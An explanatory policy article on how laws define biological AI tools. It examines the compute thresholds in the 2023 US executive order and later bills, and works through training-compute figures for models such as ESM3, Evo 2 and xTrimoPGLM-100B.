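# Defining biological AI tools for regulation: categories, thresholds and loopholes

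## Biological AI tools and the problem of defining them in law

A biological AI tool is an AI model or program trained on biological data or built for biological tasks. Scientists use these tools to predict protein shapes, estimate the effects of mutations, propose new enzymes and drugs, and, more recently, generate long DNA sequences. Most of this is ordinary research, but a small share of the tools might help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Since 2023, several governments have tried to write rules for these riskier tools.

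A rule on biological AI tools has to define them. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out tools that its drafters meant to cover. For example, a statute covering "AI tools that design new proteins" would miss a model that predicts how easily a virus spreads from its genome, because that model doesn't design anything. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers tools that the drafters had no reason to regulate. If the statute instead covered "any AI model trained on biological data", a graduate student using a model to sort yeast enzymes by heat tolerance would have to file paperwork. One definition can have both faults, since this reworded statute might still miss a chatbot that learned from ordinary text and can operate a protein-design program.

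Drafters care about the risk of misuse, but nobody has a good way to measure it directly. They usually use a proxy that is easy to check, such as the type of training data or the amount of computing power, and hope that it tracks the risk.

### What the tools take in and put out

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, using one of twenty letters for each amino acid in the chain. They write DNA the same way, with four letters. A protein chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which a computer can store as a list of atomic coordinates. This structure largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Most biological AI tools predict a structure from a sequence, generate a new sequence from a structure, or predict a property from either one.

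*Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), a review published by the US National Academies, sorts the models by what they do with such data. Foundation models learn statistical patterns from very large unlabelled collections, such as hundreds of millions of protein sequences, and can then be used for many tasks. Predictive models map one type of data to another. Design models propose new molecules, often by combining a model that generates candidates with one that scores them. In Hie's example, a generator proposes three proteins, a predictor rates two of them as good, and only those two go on to the laboratory. Because prediction is often part of design, it will be hard to define where design tools end in a law that covers only them.

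ESM3, a protein model from the US company EvolutionaryScale, combines several of these roles. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how ESM3's developers trained the model to predict randomly hidden parts of proteins' sequences, structures and functional descriptions. A user can supply any fragment, such as the positions of a few atoms and a keyword for the function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The developers used it to generate new fluorescent proteins, the molecules that make jellyfish glow, and made the candidates in the laboratory. One glowed brightly although its sequence matched the nearest known fluorescent protein at only 58% of positions.

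The training method is close to the one used for text language models, and the terminology has carried over. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes ESM3 as a large language model. That label would be misleading in law because ESM3 cannot answer questions in English. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), an early attempt to distinguish language models from biological design tools, classifies models by their output. Under this approach, a model that mostly produces genetic sequences counts as a design tool, even if its internal structure closely resembles a chatbot's.

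Sandbrink also argued that the two families carry different risks, because chatbots mainly help people with little expertise, by explaining and troubleshooting, while design tools mainly extend what experts can do. The argument is based on past weapons programmes, which often failed because they lacked know-how, and on reasoning about where the tools were heading, rather than on experiments with design tools.

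The families also differ in how easy they are to check. A specialist can judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous by reading it. *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comment on a draft federal guideline, points out that even an expert may be unable to tell from a DNA or protein sequence alone whether the molecule would do harm. Finding out can take laboratory work that is itself risky. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, argues that chatbot testers mostly look for dangerous knowledge that experts already have, whereas testing a biological tool may produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before.

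The families are becoming harder to distinguish because chatbots can now run biological tools directly, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes.

### Training compute and eight test models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters in law because several rules apply only above a set amount, a compute threshold. For models built like language models there is a standard estimate:

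training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of data it reads, and in a protein sequence each amino acid is usually one token. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

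ESM3 is a good test of the formula that estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, because EvolutionaryScale trained the model in several sizes and the policy literature has sometimes mixed them up. Hayes and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 98 billion parameters for the model "at its largest scale". Their table of configurations lists that version with 98.5 billion parameters and about 1.8 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* launch post gives the same order of magnitude. The small version, whose weights anyone can download, has 1.4 billion parameters. In the supplement to the journal version of the paper, Hayes et al. (2025) state that this open model trained for up to 200,000 steps. The corresponding row of their table shows about 320 billion tokens and 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, the same compute figure the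 formula gives.

The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 therefore cannot be the small model's, though it has appeared beside that model. The small model's figure is about 400 times lower, and a threshold of 10^23 falls between the two.

A subtler mistake is to calculate training compute from the size of the dataset. The ESM3 dataset holds 771 billion unique tokens, and the small model would have used about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP if it had processed each of them once. It actually processed fewer than half that many, while the large model processed the equivalent of the whole dataset more than twice. A regulator checking a developer's figure has to ask how many tokens the model processed in training.

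Parameter counts are also misleading. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the large ESM3. The Johns Hopkins guide puts its compute at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP and calls it double the size of ESM3, which is true only of its compute. The formula implies that Evo 2 processed roughly 9.4 trillion tokens.

Halstead reports only that two other large models appear to exceed 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that a 2023 US executive order set for models of biological sequences. One is xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters. A model of that size crosses the threshold after training on about 170 billion tokens. The other is Galactica, which Meta trained mainly on scientific papers, with some protein sequences and chemical formulas.

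The formula fits less well outside this group. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, has a specialised design, and its developers described its training run by the hardware used and the number of days it took. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, analysed 361 biology models and could estimate compute for only 163. It found that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models.

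These models and two generic cases cover most of what a definition has to deal with. The small predictor in the table represents the many academic models made by fine-tuning an existing protein model, which means training it further on a narrow dataset. Fine-tuning a model with 650 million parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. The agent is a general chatbot that can write code and call other programs.

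| Test model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data | Output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | Sequences, structures and functions of 2.78 billion proteins | New or completed proteins | Closed, commercial |
| ESM3-open, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10^21 | Similar, without viral sequences and listed dangerous agents | New or completed proteins | Open weights |
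| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Above 10^23 | 940 million protein sequences | Predicted properties, new sequences | Weights public in compressed form |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | DNA from across life, without certain viral sequences | DNA sequences, predicted effects of mutations | Open weights |
| Galactica-120B | Above 10^23 | Scientific text, some protein and chemical strings | Text, some sequences | Open weights |
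| AlphaFold 2 | No FLOP total from its developers; far below the largest protein language models | Protein sequences and known structures | Predicted structures | Open weights |
| Small fine-tuned predictor of pathogen properties (generic) | About 4 × 10^17, plus the base model's | A narrow set of pathogen sequences | A score or label | Usually code, sometimes weights |
| General language-model agent (generic) | Around 10^26 for the largest | Mostly text and code | Text, code, commands to other tools | Mostly hosted, some open weights |

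### Five scholarly definitions

Researchers have not settled on a name for these tools, and each name covers a different set of them. The definitions below were written to set the scope of a paper or a recommendation, not for use in statutes, so it is a little unfair to read them as a court would. But legislative drafters borrow from this literature, and a literal reading shows where the wording fails.

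Sandbrink defines a "biological design tool" as one that has learned from biological data and "can help design new proteins or other biological agents". Both versions of ESM3 qualify, as do xTrimoPGLM-100B and Evo 2. The pathogen predictor does not, and Sandbrink mentions tools of that kind separately, as having related implications. AlphaFold 2 is a borderline case. It predicts a protein's shape from a supplied sequence, but designers use those predictions to check their candidates, so it "can help", and Sandbrink lists it among the influential tools. However, his summary table uses the narrower phrase "used for designing", which seems to exclude AlphaFold 2. Galactica and the agent belong in his language model category.

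The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected to the term because, it argued, some worrying capabilities have nothing to do with design, such as using a pathogen's genomes to forecast how a disease will spread. It preferred "biological AI models", which it defined as "AI systems which include biological information, data, and outputs". This definition covers both AlphaFold 2 and the forecasting model, but it sets no minimum for biological content, so a chatbot that has been trained on biology textbooks and writes about cells would also meet it. The Center clearly did not mean to include chatbots, since the same document contrasts biological AI models with GPT-4, but this is clear only from the surrounding text.

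*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a paper in *PLOS Computational Biology* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, several of them at Johns Hopkins, uses the same phrase in a box. Its main text has a different definition: "models trained on or capable of meaningfully manipulating substantial quantities of biological data". Because of the "or", an agent that can load a file of genomes, edit it and pass it to another program qualifies whatever it was trained on, so the definition deliberately includes general chatbots. But "substantial quantities" narrows the definition. A predictor fine-tuned on a few thousand sequences may fall short unless the data used to train its base model also counts, which the definition doesn't specify.

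Halstead added a purpose to the definition, describing AI-enabled biological tools as learning from biological data "in order to perform tasks that support biological research and engineering". He names AlphaFold 2 as an example, and his category also includes platforms that automate laboratory experiments. The purpose clause excludes the general agent, because its developers built it for general use. Galactica is harder to classify, because Meta meant it to help scientists but only part of its data was biological. Halstead counts it among the biological tools above the compute threshold. A purpose test also depends heavily on how developers describe their products, which is awkward in a rule that has to bind people who don't want to comply.

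The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, relies on breadth instead. Its researchers Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, describe "narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data". AlphaFold 2 clearly fits. ESM3 and Evo 2 are narrow compared with a chatbot but very broad compared with a structure predictor. They fit if "narrow" means confined to biology, but if it means built for one job, the definition excludes the largest models in the field. The definition also gives no measure for "highly capable", so the small predictor could fall inside or outside it.

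Single words also cause trouble in official texts. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, asked for comments on chemical and biological models, which it defined as models that can help analyse, predict or generate "novel" sequences, structures or functions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), advised removing "novel". A model samples from patterns in existing data, so it is hard to say when an output is new, and nobody should have to prove novelty before a safety rule applies. That advice seems right, because the word would have given developers a way to dispute whether a rule covered them without improving the definition. The word "primarily" is more useful. An article in Tech Policy Press limits the category to models "trained primarily on biological data and serving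 biological tasks", which excludes the agent and almost certainly Galactica. But a developer could avoid this definition by mixing enough ordinary text into the training data that it is no longer primarily biological, perhaps without reducing the model's biological abilities.

The definitions mostly give the same result for the large sequence models, but they differ on AlphaFold 2, the small predictor, Galactica and the agent. None of them distinguishes the closed ESM3 from the open one, although the two differ about 400-fold in compute, in whether their training data included viruses, and in who can obtain the weights.

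### Why one category is too coarse

Even a definition that covered every biological AI tool and nothing else would be a poor trigger for regulation, because the tools have so little in common. Halstead judges that most of them pose limited risks. This is expert opinion, and he noted that nobody had published a risk assessment of these tools at the time, but it fits what the tools are for.

The best picture of the field comes from a survey that Epoch AI published in 2026, with money from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Epoch AI searched academic databases for papers that introduced new biology models since September 2024, then used language models to narrow about 34,000 results to 1,196 models in nine categories, adapted from an earlier index of biological tools. Protein engineering and the design of small drug-like molecules make up about half. Models that predict the properties of pathogens,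 which have the most obvious bearing on misuse, are a smaller category. The count also includes general-purpose models, among them frontier chatbots.

Universities made the great majority of these models. Companies are prominent only among the 72 that Epoch AI listed as notable for citations, prestige or wide use. The United States and China together account for most of the total, and about 29% of the models with known makers came from international collaborations. Regulation would therefore often apply to grant-funded research groups, whereas chatbot rules can be written for a handful of large firms with legal departments. Halstead warns that because developers are spread over so many institutions and countries, voluntary norms are hard to sustain and some developers might move to escape binding ones.

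Much of the work is public. The code to run the model is open for 58% of the models, the training data for 46%, the training code for 28% and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% are available solely through a controlled interface. Halstead wrote that the vast majority of cutting-edge tools were open source, which seems too strong for the field as a whole, given how few models have open weights. Still, where code and data are both public, a competent group can often retrain a small model. Openness limits what a rule can achieve after a model is released, because anyone with the weights can remove a safeguard or train the model further on data its developers left out.

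Few models have safeguards that could be removed. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the models, and frontier chatbots account for over half of those. Excluding the chatbots, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. Some of these, including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, had certain viral and other pathogen sequences removed from their training data. Risk assessments before release are about as rare, at 2.5%.

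The true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher than reported, because a language model annotated 1,124 of the entries without human review. The researchers did check by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, so false positives are unlikely, but this check would not have caught safeguards that the language model missed. Information on makers is also missing for about 28% of the models, and what drug companies build in-house is mostly hidden from outsiders. A low rate of safeguards does not imply a high rate of danger, since some tools, such as one that predicts how a drug candidate binds to a human receptor, may not need any.

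Size is also a poor way to classify these tools. Where compute figures exist, they range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data limits biological models more than a lack of compute does, perhaps especially for capabilities relevant to misuse. If so, a small model with the right data could matter more than a large one without it.

In its reply to the AI Safety Institute, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed keeping a broad definition but looking closely at only a few of the models it covers. These would be models whose developers claim a capability of concern (an ability that experts have listed as dangerous if misused), models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and any biological model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The center wanted officials to revisit the FLOP threshold regularly as the technology changed.

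## The 2023 US executive order on models trained on biological sequences

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required some AI developers to report to the federal government on their models. For most models, the requirement applied above 10^26 operations of training compute, more than any publicly known model had used. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", it applied above 10^23 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold one thousand times lower (Federal Register, 2023).

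The order doesn't explain either number. *Risky Business*, an article from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that biological tools need less compute than chatbots to become highly capable, because their tasks and training data are narrower. This is a likely reason for the lower number.

### What developers had to report

Companies above either threshold had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they secured those weights, and the results of red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on certain risks, including whether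 the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons.

The order only required companies to report information, and they didn't need permission to train or release a model. Halstead notes that no US regulation required developers of biological tools to assess the risks or to hold back a tool that looked too dangerous. A needless report would have taken a laboratory some staff time, so defining the covered models precisely mattered less than it would in a licensing law. The drafters seem to have written the testing requirement with chatbots in mind. Testing whether a model helps non-experts makes sense for a chatbot, but Halstead thought novices were unlikely to get biological tools to work at all.

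The thresholds, including the 10^23 figure and the wording around it, applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the "technical conditions" for reporting. The order told the Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State and Defense, among others, before defining these conditions, and to update them regularly. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, noted that officials could use this discretion to bring more models under the order.

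The order's structure leaves some uncertainty about which models companies must report. The reporting duty applies to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", defined as models trained on "broad data", with "at least tens of billions of parameters", useful in many contexts, and good at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security or public health. Covington's summary read the duty as covering only models that present such a risk and also meet the technical conditions. On that reading, many biological models would be exempt. A DNA model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, but it has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model. A model trained only on proteins would also hardly count as trained on broad data.

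The interim clause supports the opposite reading, since it requires Commerce to demand reports for "any model" above the thresholds. This reading seems better, because a special threshold for biology would otherwise have had very little effect.

### "Primarily", "sequence" and "operations"

The order doesn't specify how to measure whether training data is "primarily" biological. A developer could count tokens, examples or compute, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a company trains a model on 7.9 trillion tokens of text and 2.1 trillion tokens of protein sequences. Proteins make up 21% of the tokens. But if a protein averages 300 tokens and a text document averages 1,500, the dataset holds 7 billion proteins and about 5.3 billion documents, so 57% of the examples are biological.

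Repeated data causes a similar problem. If a developer trains once on a trillion text tokens and four times on 300 billion protein tokens, proteins are 23% of the dataset but 55% of what the model processes. Such repetition is plausible, since the large ESM3 processed the equivalent of its whole dataset more than twice. It is also uncertain whether "primarily" means more than half. In a mixture of 40% biology, 30% text and 30% computer code, biology is the largest part but not a majority.

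The order doesn't define "biological sequence data", the phrase it uses in its reporting test. Strings of DNA, RNA or protein letters clearly count. Atomic coordinates, microscope images and measurements of gene activity in single cells are biological data but not sequences in the ordinary sense, so a developer might not have to report a model trained mostly on them unless training used more than 10^26 operations. The order does define "omics", a broader term that covers the proteins, nucleic acids and other molecules of a cell, so the drafters had wider language available but didn't use it in the test. Models of small drug-like molecules are another doubtful case, because chemists often write these molecules as strings of characters that aren't obviously biological.

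ESM3 would probably have counted as a sequence model, even though EvolutionaryScale describes it as working with more than sequence alone. AlphaFold 3 is harder to classify. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, gives its training compute as 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP and treats it as above the order's compute threshold. But its developer could have argued that the training data was not primarily sequence data, because a structure predictor also learns from known structures.

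The term "operations" was also ambiguous. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a third in a single step, which a developer could count as one operation or two. If Rivera's figure counts each step as two, a developer counting it as one would put AlphaFold 3 at 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that counts each multiply-and-add as two.

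The threshold is hardest to apply to fine-tuned models. "Trained using" 10^23 operations could refer to a single training run or to all the computing that produced the model's weights. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Evo 2, that is less than 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the threshold. If the original 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP also counts, a laboratory that fine-tunes Evo 2 would have to report to the government even for a project on yeast. If it doesn't count, almost no adaptation of an existing model would be covered, whatever data the laboratory added.

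The same ambiguity affects chatbots. A company might train a language model on text with 10^25 FLOP, then continue training it on DNA with another 2 × 10^23. The second stage uses only biological data and exceeds the threshold by itself, but it accounts for only about 2% of the compute across both stages. The Bureau's proposed rule defined training to include fine-tuning, but it didn't specify whether to add successive runs together.

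### How many models crossed the line

The first clear picture of the order's reach came in January 2024 from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Its researchers gathered nearly a hundred models from benchmarks, reviews and a public model library, along with 30 datasets of biological sequences, and plotted the training compute of 46 systems. They highlighted one biological model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It has 100 billion parameters and had processed about a trillion protein tokens, which gives

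6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

or six times the threshold. The true figure may be higher, because the developers were still training the model when they described it. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The one model above the threshold came from China, where Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research developed it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government collect information from industry for national defence, and the Bureau's proposed rule covered only "U.S. persons", meaning people in the United States, its citizens and permanent residents, and organisations under its jurisdiction. In January 2024, there may therefore have been no biological model on which Commerce could have demanded a report. The order also covered foreign customers who train large models on American cloud computers, but the interim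 threshold for that provision was 10^26 operations, with no lower figure for biology. The large version of ESM3, which an American company announced later in 2024, was a clearer case of a model subject to reporting.

Epoch AI expected more models to follow, as it estimated that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years. At that rate, the models just under the threshold could have had successors above it within about a year. The estimate was uncertain, because the researchers had to leave out the smallest models to fit a trend. When Villalobos and Atanasov extended the dataset to more than 360 models in 2025, they found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards. A fixed threshold would therefore have caught new biological models more slowly than the first study suggested. By contrast, *Trends in Frontier AI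 Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 general models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Experts also reached different conclusions about Galactica. Epoch AI judged that it probably fell outside the biological rule because biological data was a minority of its training data. Halstead listed it among the three models above the compute threshold, to show how few biological tools the requirements applied to in practice. Both statements can be true, since a model can exceed the threshold without being primarily biological, but Halstead seems to have counted Galactica as covered. Elsewhere in the same article, he wrote that the threshold might apply to only one existing model. If people who had studied the order closely could arrive at different counts, developers could have done so in good faith too.

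The interim test gives the following results for the eight test models, if the reporting duty covered any model above the thresholds.

| Test model | Compute compared with 10^23 FLOP | Primarily biological sequences? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | About 11 times above | Probably, though it also learned from structures and functions | Probably covered |
| ESM3-open | About 37 times below | Probably | Not covered |
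| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 times above | Yes | Meets the test, but its developers are in China |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 22 times above | Yes | Meets the test, if a research institute counts as a "company" |
| Galactica-120B | Above | Probably not | Probably not covered |
| AlphaFold 2 | Below | Unclear, since it learned from sequences and structures | Not covered |
| Small fine-tuned predictor | About 250,000 times below | Yes | Not covered, unless it inherits compute from a very large base model |
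| General language-model agent | Around 1,000 times above for the largest | No | Covered only above 10^26 FLOP |

### Mixing in text to escape the threshold

Epoch AI's study also identified a loophole. Developers could train a model on a large amount of biological data using between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP without reporting it, as long as biology made up a minority of the training data. The biological threshold did not apply to such a model, and its compute was below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

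Take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Language models of that size typically process around ten trillion tokens, which by the standard formula implies about 170 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. If the average protein has 300 amino acids, at one token each, then all of them together come to

7 × 10^9 × 300 = 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

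or about 21% of the training data. Epoch AI assumed a shorter average of 200 amino acids, which gives 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14%. The ESM3 dataset averages about 277 tokens per protein, including some that describe structure and function, so both assumptions are reasonable. Either way, the developer could train on every known protein sequence and still have a model that was mostly text.

Each token takes about the same amount of computing, so 21% of the tokens account for roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would have used 21 times the biological threshold on proteins alone, and about twice the entire training compute of the largest ESM3, without having to report anything. Epoch AI thought that such a model might match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones that did have to report. Nobody had shown this, and a model that divides its parameters between English and proteins could well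 be worse at proteins than a specialist model of the same size. But the order distinguished models by their share of biological data, which isn't by itself a measure of how much biology a model has learned.

A developer could also use the loophole on purpose. A company training a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion protein tokens, the scale of xTrimoPGLM-100B, could make biology a minority of the data by adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Total compute would double to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still only about 1/80 of the general threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the general point that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the percentage of biological data.

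Few companies would probably have doubled their computing bill to avoid a reporting duty, though a licence or ban based on the same definition would have given them a stronger incentive. Under the order itself, AI companies were more likely to escape the definition by accident, because they have ordinary commercial reasons to add scientific data to general models.

One way to fix this would be to apply the rule to any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences, whatever their share of the training data. This would cover the mixed 10^25 FLOP model, and developers could no longer avoid the rule by adding text. But it would also cover a general model trained at that scale if just 1% of its tokens were biological sequences, and developers would have to track what their data contained. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed that policymakers consider both the amount and the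 kind of data. A trillion tokens from soil bacteria raise different concerns from a much smaller set of pathogen data, and later proposals to classify datasets by hazard try to account for this difference.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, and an agency can estimate the total from the number of parameters and tokens. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished model, suitable tests and people qualified to interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes compute as relatively straightforward to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

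*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats training compute as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and supporters of compute thresholds don't usually claim that compute measures danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) limits its role further, arguing that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The paper approves of how the order used compute. That approval seems fair, because the order attached only reporting duties to the threshold and left most academic laboratories alone.

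Some evidence also suggests that compute matters in biology. Epoch AI noted in a study that protein language models had benefited greatly from scaling up, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. Larger models are often better than smaller ones of similar design and purpose.

The relationship looks much weaker across different kinds of biological tools. Rivera compares AlphaFold 3 with RFdiffusion, a University of Washington program that designs new proteins. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 640 times less than AlphaFold 3 and nearly 500 times less than the order's threshold. In Rivera's view, the ability to design entirely new proteins could create more hazards than the ability to predict structures, yet only AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, was above the threshold. A ranking of tools by compute can therefore differ widely from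 an expert's ranking of concern. The comparison depends on a judgement about which ability is riskier, and because the programs do different jobs, it doesn't rule out that more compute would make either one riskier.

His other example compares models on the same task, using ProteinGym, a set of public tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. Among 72 models with reported results, GEMME, a lightweight program with only a handful of parameters, ranked tenth and beat some much larger protein language models. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure potential for misuse. But if compute doesn't reliably predict how well a model does an ordinary scientific task, it probably won't predict how dangerous the model is either.

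Halstead attributes the difference to the variety of biological tools. More compute generally makes a chatbot more capable, but he considers it unclear how well compute tracks capability and risk among tools that have so little in common. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that compute thresholds are impractical for biological tools because these tools take so much less compute to develop than general models.

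Technical progress weakens the proxy further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), or improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer during use. The paper is mainly about general AI, but its reasoning is not specific to chatbots. A threshold that looks sensible when officials set it can therefore become too high over time.

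Calling compute a first filter answers only some of these objections. Reviewers can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, with some paperwork, but they never examine a dangerous model that it misses. For biological tools, missed models are the larger worry. Lowering the threshold far enough to include RFdiffusion would also bring in ESM3-open and many academic models, yet the small pathogen predictor among the test models would still be below it by a factor of about 500.

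The models above the threshold may not be the ones that most need attention. Safeguards are rare among biological models, but Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. A high threshold applies to large, well-funded developers, some of whom were already taking precautions.

Rivera concludes that policymakers should replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, which would apply once a model could do something that experts had identified as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum also considers capability the better proxy. Rivera admits that capability is harder to use, because few suitable tests exist for biological tools and many of the usual performance scores are difficult to translate into risk. Compute is a poor measure, but agencies can apply it now, which probably explains why policymakers keep returning to it.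 A sensible compromise would be to keep compute as one trigger among several, without treating models below the threshold as safe.

### The Commerce Department's proposal and the revocation

The Commerce Department began to apply the order on January 26, 2024, with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. On September 11, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule that would have turned this one-off survey into regular reporting. Developers would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter of any relevant training planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days.

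The proposed regulation omits the biological threshold. It covers models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations, whatever the data. The preamble mentions the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, but says only that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey". The Bureau had therefore not abandoned the threshold, but it left biological models out of the quarterly system and didn't clarify "primarily" or "sequence".

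The Bureau may have had practical reasons for the split. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Quarterly reporting would be a heavier burden for the universities and research institutes that make most biological models. The order had referred only to "companies", but the proposed rule defined the term in a way that could include academic institutions and research centres.

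Deferring biology to a survey also created legal uncertainty. The order's interim test was to last only until Commerce defined technical conditions. If the Bureau had finalised a rule that mentioned only the threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could have argued that the interim test, including its biological threshold, no longer applied.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, a little under 15 months after it set the biological threshold and before Commerce had finalised the rule. He did so in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked dozens of other orders and told officials to review the actions that agencies had taken under the revoked orders.

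Executive Order 14409 of 2026 takes up some of the same tasks as the 2023 order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its oversight of advanced models as voluntary and short of licensing. The government asks companies to share frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The 2023 order's general threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in later US bills and state laws, while the EU uses 10^23 for a different purpose, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

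## US frontier-model bills and state laws

On December 19, 2024, a month before President Trump revoked the 2023 order, US Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The bill classified models partly by what their developers had built them to do, and its definition of a covered model explicitly mentioned biology.

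The bill would have given the government far more power than the order did, so a badly drawn definition would have burdened developers with much more than a needless report. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to evaluate it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the developer hadn't done enough to address those risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

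### The biology branch of S. 5616

A covered model had to meet three conditions. Its training had to use more than 10^26 operations. It had to be either "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or "designed to produce outputs relating to biology" or to one of four other sensitive fields, including chemistry. It also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". The logical structure was

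more than 10^26 operations AND (general-purpose OR designed for a listed field) AND accessible in the United States

The "or" applies only inside the brackets. A biology model didn't have to be general-purpose, but it still needed 10^26 operations, and no specialised biological model was anywhere near that. The large version of ESM3, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, had the highest published figure among the test models that existed at the time:

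10^26 ÷ (1.07 × 10^24) ≈ 93

Evo 2, which came out two months later, was still too small by a factor of about 44.

The standard formula shows how much data it would take to close the gap. ESM3 has 98.5 billion parameters, so a model of that size reaches the threshold after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.85 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens

or 170 trillion. All the protein sequences that Epoch AI counted in public databases come to about 2.1 trillion tokens, so the developer would have had to train on every one of them about 80 times. A developer who used each protein once would have needed a model with about 8 trillion parameters. DNA is more plentiful, but a model the size of Evo 2 would still have needed about 420 trillion tokens, against the 9.4 trillion or so that Evo 2 processed.

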